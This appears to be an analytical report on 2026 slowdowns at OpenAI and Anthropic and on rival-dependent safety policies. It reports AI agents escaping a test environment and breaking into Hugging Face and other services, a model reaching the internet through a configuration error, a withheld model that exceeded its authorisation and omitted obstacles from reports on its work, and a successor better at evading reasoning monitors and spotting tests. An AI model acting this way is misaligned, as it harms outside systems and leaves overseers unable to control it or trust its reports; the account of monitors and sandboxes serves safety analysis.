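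| Withholding of GPT-6.1 Astra | 28 September | Never released | 50 days until its replacement |

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped from their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It announced the pause on 18 August, after it had ended, without giving the exact dates (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026)).

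In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that its largest planned reinforcement learning run, for a future version of the still unreleased Astra, remained on hold. On 7 August, OpenAI had concluded that Astra might be able to find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human guidance, and its Preparedness Framework requires safeguards for such a model even during development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier developer had previously committed to slowing work on its own model for this reason. OpenAI wanted to check its safeguards and its models' behaviour in smaller runs first. It restarted the large run on 28 August but kept some smaller experimental runs on hold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

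On 20 September, a research model used a configuration error to reach the internet during training. OpenAI paused again, this time stopping both reinforcement learning on its frontier models and its internal use of them. Some news reports, including NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*, date the incident to 2 September. OpenAI's statement of 23 October, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Is Now Training Its Most Advanced Models Without The Internet* (2026), gives 20 September. According to OpenAI's post, as quoted by the news agency ANI, training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began. Only 20 September fits that timing, so the reports that give 2 September probably dropped a zero.

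On 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra as planned. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

### What OpenAI had ready and what it had to build

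OpenAI may already have had adequate safeguards in July. It later tested the production safeguards that protect the models it sells and concluded that they would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, though this is the company's judgement of its own product. The research agents were running without the usual protections because OpenAI had expected the test environment to contain them, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

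OpenAI left some of the protections off because a safeguard that makes a model refuse to attack computers would spoil a test of how well it can attack them. A monitor that stops the model only when it leaves the test would not interfere in this way. OpenAI monitored its internal coding agents and its frontier reinforcement learning, but it had not extended this monitoring to every run in which a model used tools.

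In August, OpenAI had to install stronger protections in many places at once. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed its research workloads one by one to decide which could safely resume. Engineers strengthened the sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted code), separated risky work from the internet, and removed shared services and standing permissions that an attacker could use.

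This took longer than two weeks. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra's training and evaluation workloads had still not moved to the new environments. OpenAI moved safety and alignment work first, which makes sense because it needed those results to decide whether to restart the rest.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring in August. The new system resembles Anthropic's cascade of jailbreak classifiers. Detectors read the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and any available reasoning. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

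By September OpenAI had much more in place, including the "offline world", a stored copy of part of the web in which models can learn to browse, search and use applications. The offline world was already in use on 20 September, when the research model escaped from it, although some coverage treats it as new in October. OpenAI had kept a few connections between the training environment and the outside for purposes such as logging and authentication.

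During the 11-day pause, OpenAI looked for and fixed further weaknesses, tightened its network restrictions, and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems. On 29 September it published guidelines recommending that monitors automatically pause a suspicious run and alert a person, The Indian Express reported. If this works, a developer may need to stop only one run after a later incident, instead of all of them.

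AI agents did much of the searching for flaws. OpenAI had teams of them, running on its most capable cybersecurity models, try to break out of its research systems, and they found several previously unknown flaws. Greg Brockman said these tools had made the company far more secure than its staff could have made it unassisted. He has an obvious interest in praising them, but the claim is plausible because escaping from a sandbox has a clear measure of success, as did the alignment failures that Chen and colleagues gave their agents.

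Outsiders have confirmed little of this. On 22 October, METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and Redwood Research reported several new weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents take hundreds of actions without being monitored. OpenAI told the two organisations that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

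### Whether earlier preparation would have shortened the pauses

Judging by the list of what OpenAI had to build, earlier preparation would probably have shortened the August pause. Strong sandboxes, separate networks and limited permissions are familiar security measures, and most of the work was installing them across a large research system. OpenAI could have started before July without waiting for a more capable model. It could also have extended its existing monitors to more workloads. Moving the workloads one at a time would still have taken weeks, but OpenAI could have done it while training continued.

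The case is weaker for September. The agents that searched for flaws depended on OpenAI's best models, which were much better at this than earlier ones. In OpenAI's test on 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, Astra succeeded far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and used far less text. A search in the spring might therefore have missed some of the flaws that OpenAI repaired in September. This is computer security work, the field Cotton-Barratt uses for comparison, and the company will have to repeat it because a stronger model may find new flaws next year.

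The work done in August probably helped in September. The second pause was three days shorter even though it covered more of OpenAI's frontier work, but the incident was also smaller and the company had better models to help with repairs.

Some of Astra's safety also came from earlier work. In tests based on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave models very difficult tasks and the opportunity to attack nearby security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, attempted an attack in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. OpenAI attributed Astra's better behaviour to several long-running projects, some of which changed pretraining. A developer can't make such changes during a two-week pause, because pretraining has already finished.

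### What became of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI never released GPT-6.1 Astra, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes as scrapped. It released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November. If the new model was a repaired version of the old one, most of what OpenAI had spent on training was still useful, but the loss was much larger if the company trained the new model separately.

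The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra differed from the training pauses because OpenAI had no safeguard to finish installing. Monitors in its products could already stop unauthorised actions, but OpenAI treated them as a backup and wanted future models never to trigger them. The model itself needed to behave better. OpenAI said, for example, that it wasn't good enough at staying within its authorisation or at telling users what kind of work it had done.

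The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, seems to have improved only partly on the original GPT-6 Astra. According to OpenAI's system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, it performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. That is close to one of the two faults for which OpenAI had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra. The withheld model may have been much worse, so the delay could still have been worthwhile, but OpenAI evidently did not require each new model to be at least as safe as the last on every measure.

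GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. Mowshowitz argued that similar alignment scores might therefore mean that OpenAI was losing ground on safety. A more capable model needs to behave better to be equally safe, and a model that recognises a test may behave well only during it. OpenAI's scores don't show whether he is right, but they are weak evidence that 50 more days produced a safer model than the one customers already had.

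### What the decisions cost

OpenAI's two training pauses lasted 25 days in total, but some work continued during both. In August, the company continued smaller training runs and evaluations, and in September it used some of its most capable models to test its defences. The processors reserved for a paused run could also do other work, so OpenAI lost less than 25 days of computing. It still said the August work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

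The delay caused by the hold on the largest run is harder to estimate. OpenAI called the run "planned" in August but wrote in September that it had "restarted" the run, so it isn't clear how much training had already taken place. The delay began only on the day the run would otherwise have started. If that was in late July, the company lost about a month.

The September pause also affected employees who used frontier models at work. Earlier that month, OpenAI had reported 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday (Constantin, 2026, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*). The pause covered eight working days, so if all those agents had stopped, the company would have lost nearly 25 agent-workdays per person. The actual loss was probably much smaller, because employees could give a lot of this work to older models.

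Monitoring may slow OpenAI's work more than the pauses in the long run. OpenAI estimated that it adds roughly 20% to the computing used by the models being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. At that rate, work that took 100 units of computing takes 120, so with a fixed number of processors the company can do about 17% less of it. Over a year, that equals losing two months of monitored work, which is more than twice the length of the two pauses.

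This calculation assumes that the overhead stays at 20% and that computing limits the work. Monitoring would take up a smaller share of OpenAI's total computing, because the estimate covers only monitored inference, the computing a model uses to produce its output. Reinforcement learning also requires computing to update the model. If monitored inference took up 30% of the company's computing (an invented figure), monitoring would add 6% to the total. OpenAI didn't give the actual share in its August post.

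OpenAI's monitors add 20% overhead, much more than the roughly 1% that Anthropic's latest jailbreak classifiers add. The monitors have to look for data theft, destructive actions, unauthorised access and attempts to defeat safeguards in all kinds of work. The difference is some evidence that catching a model's own misbehaviour adds more overhead than catching a user's request for help with weapons. But the two figures come from different systems, and OpenAI may reduce its overhead as Anthropic did.

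OpenAI has also reserved what it calls substantial computing power for continuous attacks on its own training environments. It now includes the results in its safety cases, the arguments it must make before it can proceed with frontier training and evaluation. Some of the emergency work of September has therefore become a regular expense. In November OpenAI acknowledged that its new requirements slow the release of models.

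Training offline could have a hidden drawback if models learn less from stored pages than from the live web. OpenAI says that live access is unnecessary for training and most evaluations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*. The company plans to keep the restriction until better safeguards justify wider access. GPT-6.2 Astra outperformed GPT-6 Astra on several tests six weeks after training resumed, so the restriction has evidently not stopped progress, though much of the new model's training may have happened before the restriction began.

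OpenAI's posts on the August pause don't estimate lost revenue. Withholding GPT-6.1 Astra lost OpenAI only the extra sales an improved model would have brought in, since customers could still buy GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September. Its replacement, which gives a rough idea of what customers were waiting for, cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 20% less than GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it also scored 5.2 points higher on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. If GPT-6.1 Astra offered even half of that improvement, some customers may have gone to Anthropic during the 50 days. Those who stayed kept paying the higher price, which would have offset part of the loss.

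OpenAI warned that Astra's monitors would also sometimes slow or stop customers' legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user can review a paused task and let it continue, but when a business uses the model through the API, the task simply stops.

### Why OpenAI could afford to stop

OpenAI had little or no lead over Anthropic, so a developer in its position that could wait only as long as its lead lasted would hardly have paused at all. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 only days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, while OpenAI was still holding back some of its smaller runs, and both companies claimed to have the best model (Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra As AI Race Intensifies*). By the time GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, Anthropic had also released Fable 5.2.

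The pauses were short, which explains part of this. OpenAI could fall a few weeks behind, lose some sales and catch up with its next model, as long as neither company was about to gain a permanent advantage. It also continued to sell its existing models. If the first sufficiently capable system were to win the contest outright, 25 days could have been far too long. The limit set by the lead is therefore too strict for ordinary commercial competition, where a company can survive coming second.

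A slowdown among rivals is a less convincing explanation for why OpenAI was able to pause. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 19 August that Anthropic saw no need to pause. Anthropic did delay training by about six weeks in 2026, but OpenAI said it had paused without knowing whether other developers applied comparable standards. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) cites one unnamed source who described a broader shift in how AI companies thought about scaling safely, but OpenAI could not have relied on this change in attitude to protect its sales.

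The argument is somewhat stronger for September. By then, Pachocki had said that no company should keep scaling at maximum speed, and Beaumont described a wider push within the industry to slow down. OpenAI may have expected competitors to take less advantage of its delay than they would have a few months earlier, though they were still releasing models.

The likely cost of another incident seems to be the best explanation for the training pauses. OpenAI had to inform more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Another break-in could have led to lawsuits, new regulation or the loss of business customers while the company was trying to raise money. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reported that Mia Glaese, OpenAI's head of research, said everything the company was doing was meant to prevent another incident like the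 one at Hugging Face. If a second incident would have cost OpenAI more than pausing training for a few weeks, the company had a commercial reason to pause even if it was unwilling to give up anything for safety.

Such a reason is strongest just after an accident, and both training pauses followed one. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of faults it found before release, which is better evidence that the company will accept a loss before an accident happens. But it announced the decision eight days after the September escape and the day before AI executives were due to meet President Trump in Washington. It might have decided differently if neither event had been so close and it had not already been selling a model as good as GPT-6 Astra.

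## Anthropic's six-week training delay and the size of its lead

Anthropic also postponed a large training run in 2026, though no accident prompted the delay. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The essay also proposes laws to slow the whole industry. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called the delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

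In September, Amodei had made the general case for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). His reasons were that AI progress had sped up drastically since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face had shown how a swarm of agents could behave. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. Researchers could now learn much more from current models, so he thought an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

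The September essay proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed on its own only to the first. The November delay went further, because rivals that kept going could gain on the company. It was also voluntary, since Anthropic had earlier that year withdrawn its formal pledge to pause.

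### What Anthropic postponed

Reports differ on what Anthropic delayed. The summary of *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) says the model's release was delayed by six weeks. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic postponed the start of pretraining, while smaller research and development projects continue. The release will probably be delayed as well, but Amodei has not given a date for it.

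The length of the delay is also uncertain. A move "from November to January" could be as long as 13 weeks if Anthropic had planned to start on November 1 and now starts on January 31. Amodei added that he would extend the delay if the company's progress on safety and security was not good enough by then.

Anthropic is also holding back some newer models until its classifiers are better at catching misuse, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Anthropic had its weapons classifiers ready before it launched Claude Opus 4 in 2025, but this time it finished the models first. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes a pause in the general release of new advanced models, while Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* mentions only some launches. The narrower description fits better, because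 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

| Measure | What stops | What continues | When it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training delay | Pretraining of the next model | Smaller research and development | January 2027 at the earliest |
| Release hold | General release of some newer models | Sales of models already released | When safeguards against misuse are good enough |
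| Waiting period | Use of a new frontier model to make later models more capable | Safety and security research with the new model | 14 days after its training |

Anthropic is also moving technical staff to safety-related work. Mynavi News reported that dozens of employees, mainly from the reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference teams, had already switched in recent months, and that more than 100 others are now following. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that they include leaders of capabilities work, and that Amodei presented the company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

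### What the six weeks are for

Anthropic wants the delay so that it can improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft. Both are easier before pretraining than after. The company is revising its pretraining data, and it would have to repeat part of the run if it changed the data later. It also has to secure the computers before they hold weights worth stealing.

To improve security, Anthropic has begun to require that its most sensitive models be trained and run only on computing clusters with very restricted access. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* that the company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It is also replacing outside software with its own where it can. To improve alignment, it is reviewing its reinforcement learning tasks and pretraining data.

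The security work uses up some of Anthropic's lead, but it can also protect the lead by making theft of the weights less likely. If theft would erase the whole lead, and Anthropic is nine months ahead of the most likely thief, a six-week delay uses about 15% of the lead. The work would then have to lower the chance of theft by 15 percentage points to save as much of the lead, on average, as the delay uses. With a lead of only four months, it would have to lower the chance by 34 points. Those are large reductions for six weeks of work, but Anthropic has other reasons to prevent theft. The main one is that a thief could run the model without any of the company's safeguards.

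Much of this work could have started sooner. Restricted clusters and repairs to internal systems don't depend on the next model, so starting them earlier might have let Anthropic begin pretraining in November as planned. The argument for starting earlier is weaker for alignment work if Amodei is right that researchers learn the most from the latest models. The new staff may not help much by January, because those from pretraining or inference have to learn the work first. The dozens who moved earlier will probably contribute more to this model.

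Amodei said that the delay didn't follow a security incident or a credible concern about one, which partly distinguishes it from OpenAI's training pauses. But in the September essay he had written that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it, and had acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. Earlier incidents can apparently influence a company for at least a few months.

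### How far ahead Anthropic is

Amodei roughly estimates that US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He can see Anthropic's internal results but not his rivals', and he has reason to describe the race as close when he wants credit for slowing down.

Outsiders usually have to judge the race by public rankings of released models. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google says its Gemini 4 Neon ranks first on one of these, an index of coding agents from the evaluation company Artificial Analysis.

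First place in a public ranking is a poor measure of how long a company could pause development without losing its lead. The top-ranked company usually keeps working, so it might lose its position sooner if it stopped. A rival can also take first place by a margin too small to matter.

More seriously, public scores leave out models that companies withhold. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that this had probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A ranking of models on general release would not have shown that lead while it lasted, nor would it have included GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI never released.

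Scores also lag because a released model reflects decisions its developer made months earlier. A ranking in December 2026 therefore can't show that Anthropic has postponed a run. Any effect will appear when the next model would otherwise have come out. To see it sooner, outsiders would need to know what each company has in training and how well it is going, but companies keep this secret.

Even with a good measure of the capability gap, estimating Anthropic's lead in months requires knowing how fast the competitor is improving. METR, which Anthropic had invited to examine internal data and interview staff, estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If rivals have sped up as much, a gap that would have taken them four months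 to close in 2025 would now take two. METR's estimate covers only Anthropic, so applying it to rivals is a guess.

The lead over China also depends on what US companies do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts Chinese developers about six to seven months behind, but estimates that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow US companies closely. Chinese developers can train on the output of US models, copy methods that others have shown to work, or steal secrets. If all US companies held their models back for longer, Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the gap might not narrow. Anthropic would benefit much less from this effect if it delayed alone, because Chinese companies could still learn from OpenAI's and Google's latest models.

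### How much of the lead six weeks uses

The table assumes that Anthropic makes no progress during a delay and that its competitors continue at full speed. It uses a lead of two or four months over US competitors and nine months, the middle of Amodei's range, over Chinese ones.

| Lead | Share used by 6 weeks | Share used by 13 weeks | Share used by one 14-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 69% | 149% | 23% |
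| 4 months | 34% | 75% | 11% |
| 9 months | 15% | 33% | 5% |

If Anthropic had a two-month lead, a six-week delay would leave it less than three weeks ahead, and a three-month delay, the longest that "November to January" could mean, would put it a month behind. With a nine-month lead, it would still be ahead after either delay.

These are upper limits, because Anthropic has not stopped its other research. It can keep improving its training methods until pretraining starts, so the January run should produce a better model than the November run would have. The forecaster Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thought his model slightly understated the effect.

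Lifland's estimate and Amodei's "very substantial" are compatible if they refer to different things. Customers may have to wait six weeks longer for the next Claude, and some will go elsewhere in that time. Progress toward much more powerful AI depends mostly on research that Anthropic is still doing. The delay could therefore noticeably reduce sales while hardly changing Anthropic's position in the longer race. Moving more than 100 technical employees out of capabilities work may slow that research more than the delay does, particularly if they don't return in January.

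The two to three days also don't measure how much the delay helps safety. Anthropic gets at least six weeks to secure and align this model before the run begins. If the delay shortens the lead so little, it is worthwhile, which raises the question of why the company doesn't wait longer.

### How the 14-day waits add up

The waiting period applies to each new model that "advances the frontier". For the first 14 days after training, Anthropic will not use such a model in research meant to make later models more capable. Staff can use it for safety and security research once they have confirmed it is safe to use internally. Safety researchers therefore get to use the new model before capabilities researchers do, and people have time to study it before anyone uses it to help build the next one.

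Each 14-day wait sets Anthropic's research back by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new model makes research 20% faster, the work they do during the wait would have taken 11.7 days with the new model, so Anthropic loses 2.3 days. If it trained four such models a year, it would lose about nine days a year, compared with 56 if each wait stopped all research. If each new model doubled the speed of research, Anthropic would lose seven days per wait, or 28 days a year.

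The waits would matter more as AI takes over more of the research, because better models would bring larger gains in speed and might also arrive more often. Gould and Bostock (2026) simulated this in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, using the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. In the simulation, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait delayed it by 126. Lifland estimated that a 14-day wait, if developers kept to it throughout, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. The two analyses use models from the same group, so their similar results don't confirm each other.

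Even 126 days is well short of the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. If Anthropic alone lost 37 days, that would use up 61% of a two-month lead. A waiting period for every US company would not change their order much, which helps explain why Amodei wants Congress to require one of 60 to 90 days. Anthropic's shorter delay may be most useful as practice, which is why the company prepared its ASL-3 protections early. Lifland also thought the practice worthwhile.

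The rule will be hard to check. Tech Trenches objected that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as capabilities and which as safety. Much work is both, as the history of RLHF shows. A model that spends its first two weeks making Claude better at following instructions might improve both Claude's safety and its sales.

### Investors and the prospectus

Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's announcement, and raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. Shareholders could press the company to release models sooner. Amodei wrote that the company had already faced "costly delays" in launching models, both internally and commercially.

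The policy analyst Dean Ball wrote in June that a frontier model costs an enormous amount to train, and that its developer recovers much of the money in the first few months after release, before competitors catch up and profit margins shrink (quoted in Willison, 2026). Each week of delay shortens that period by a week. This applies most strongly to a finished model like Mythos, which Anthropic had already paid for when it delayed the release. A delay before pretraining is cheaper, because the company hasn't yet spent the money and can use the processors for something else.

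Anthropic had told investors about the delay before they bought shares. In its prospectus, filed on 26 October, it disclosed that it had recently decided to postpone pretraining of a new frontier model "for more than a month" to protect the weights against theft, according to Tech Trenches. In the section on risks, Anthropic warned that safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors and reduce its revenue. The passage Tech Trenches quotes doesn't mention alignment, which may have been a secondary aim that Anthropic added after deciding to wait.

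The filing is some evidence that the delay is real. Tech Trenches pointed out that outsiders never saw the original November date and won't see the day training starts, but conceded that a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The evaluators Anthropic has let in could in principle check the schedule. However, Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that AI companies have not given evaluators everything an employee can see, partly to protect their intellectual property.

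Anthropic decided on the delay before it had public shareholders, so the decision is weak evidence of how it will behave under pressure from them. January will be a better test, because if the security work is unfinished then, Anthropic will have to choose between starting anyway and announcing a second delay to people who have just bought its shares.

The stock market's first reaction was favourable but hard to interpret. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on 30 November, but MSCI was adding them to its global indexes at the close of trading that day, so funds that track those indexes had to buy. Investors may also have been impressed by Amodei's remark that Claude had sped up the development of Anthropic's own software, since shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell. Still, the rise suggests that investors did not regard a six-week delay as a disaster.

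### Whether the proposal favours Anthropic

Amodei wants Congress to require five things of frontier companies:

- risk assessments before they train a new model or use it internally
- testing by the government or by licensed outsiders, with power to block a dangerous model
- evaluators with access like an employee's
- the waiting period of 60 to 90 days
- a ban on training or deploying models above set levels of capability unless safety and security have improved to match

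Some critics see this as a leading company's attempt to keep others out. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argued that established developers would write the rules and then shut out newcomers. According to Freedom Bunker, he also complained that Amodei said a lot about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who could shut it down. HotAir's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) adds that outside evaluators could come from organisations with close ties to Anthropic and its investors.

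The concern about evaluators deserves an answer, because an evaluator who depends on a company for money or contacts may hesitate to criticise it. The argument about entry is mixed. Amodei would exempt smaller companies, so the rules would not apply to a start-up like Argil unless it tried to build frontier models. A company that did would have to pay for testing and audits without Anthropic's revenue. But the waiting period should slow the leaders more than a company that is catching up, because it restricts models with significantly greater capabilities.

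How much the voluntary delay reveals about Anthropic's motives depends on how much progress the company loses. Giving up two-thirds of its lead would be a very large sacrifice to support a lobbying campaign. If Lifland is right that the delay loses two or three days of progress, Anthropic gets favourable publicity for its proposals while giving up little. That wouldn't make the proposals wrong, but the delay would be weak evidence of sacrifice.

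Other critics think Amodei asks for too little. Lifland argued that very low risk would require many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he would pause research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. Amodei considers a pause infeasible, and also undesirable because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Mowshowitz thought the US lead was large enough to make this objection weaker than Amodei believed, and complained that Amodei didn't explain why he thinks AI can be built safely. A six-week delay would help little if the unsolved problems need years of work, although a well-protected model would still be better than a poorly protected one.

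### Whether rivals have followed

No competitor was reported to have matched the delay in the first days after the announcement. OpenAI had paused training twice by then, but for its own reasons. Google had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October, the last on 18 November. One of its managers, Logan Kilpatrick, had said in September that the company was seeing early signs of AI improving itself.

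Amodei expects good practices to spread through what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a safety practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few of these conversations, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead also speeds up the field.

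The less demanding commitment has spread more easily so far. OpenAI followed Anthropic in promising access to outside evaluators, which takes some staff time and puts some secrets at risk but doesn't delay a model. A training delay may lose a rival customers, and the rival gains more by continuing when Anthropic has stopped. Rivals therefore have less reason to follow an example that could set them back, which is Amodei's strongest argument for a law.

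A few days is too short to judge, and a rival could postpone a run without telling anyone. For five weeks, the main public record of Anthropic's own delay was a passage in the risk factors of its prospectus.

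## Company safety rules that depend on what rivals do

Anthropic's written safety rules probably did not require it to delay its next model. Since February 2026, the company has promised to delay dangerous work only under conditions that depend on its competitors, such as when it has a significant lead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind also have written policies that let them do less if other developers do less. A developer that can't afford a safeguard may therefore be able to relax the requirement instead of holding the model back.

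### Anthropic's promise before and after February 2026

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It wrote then that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety work fell behind, according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still called the policy a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable.

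The old promise had an exception that allowed Anthropic to lower its own requirements if another developer passed, or was about to pass, one of the policy's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an insider who had pushed for the 2026 change pointed to this kind of language, but accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing whatever others did.

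Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. The first is when it has developed a "highly capable" model, or will imminently, and has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. It must then wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has such a model, or is close to having one, can make that argument. Anthropic must then do at least as much as those competitors to reduce risk before it proceeds.

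Another clause commits Anthropic to making a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is significantly better than Anthropic's own and Anthropic could adopt it for about the same effort or cost as the competitor, or less. Anthropic doesn't promise to hold a model back in the meantime. The commitment doesn't cover safeguards that would cost Anthropic much more than they cost the competitor.

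In February, Anthropic defined a "highly capable" model as one that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. It has revised the definition twice since then. Under version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, dated 8 July 2026, faster progress counts only if it seems likely to keep accelerating. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, but could not greatly speed up AI research, would not trigger either promise to delay.

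Anthropic plans to keep some protections whatever its rivals do. It will maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, including classifiers at least as robust as those in its first paper on them. For models that could automate AI research, it recommends that the whole industry adopt much stronger security, enough to resist well-resourced attackers, but it writes that it cannot commit to this alone and will attempt ambitious security research instead. This difference fits the claim that cost affects what companies promise, because the classifiers were already installed and getting cheaper. But Anthropic may also be more willing to make promises about dangers it understands better.

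Anthropic's new published policy leaves it free either to continue or to stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor has already released a comparable or better one. Some coverage made the policy sound more permissive. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*, for example, reported that Anthropic said it would not stop in that case. In April, Anthropic added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and the current version says it would "strongly consider" doing so. Amodei wrote in November that the company would stop if it came to believe that building AI safely was impossible.

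### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 requires safeguards for models with "High" or "Critical" capability in fields such as biology and cybersecurity. The framework lets OpenAI adjust these requirements if another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

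The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework was much vaguer. The company described its measures as recommendations for the whole industry and said they would protect society only if all relevant organisations adopted similar ones. It added that whether it adopted them itself might depend on whether others did. It did not specify how many other developers would have to fall short before it did less, or promise to announce such a decision.

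Companies usually know little about their rivals' unreleased models and internal safeguards, so the effect of these rules depends largely on what they require when the evidence is unclear. Under OpenAI's clause, the safeguards stay in place unless the company can confirm that a rival has dropped its own. Under Anthropic's new promises, by contrast, the company must delay only if it has clear or strong evidence about its competitors. Anthropic acknowledges that it will often lack the information to decide and will have to use its judgement.

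| Policy | Condition | What the developer may or must do | If the evidence about rivals is unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other developers don't adopt similar measures | May decide not to adopt its own | Not specified |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards, but must keep them above the rival's | Safeguards stay |
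| Anthropic, May 2025 | A rival passes a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards | Safeguards stay |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | No rival will soon have a highly capable model | Must delay until risk is contained or the lead is gone | No duty to delay |

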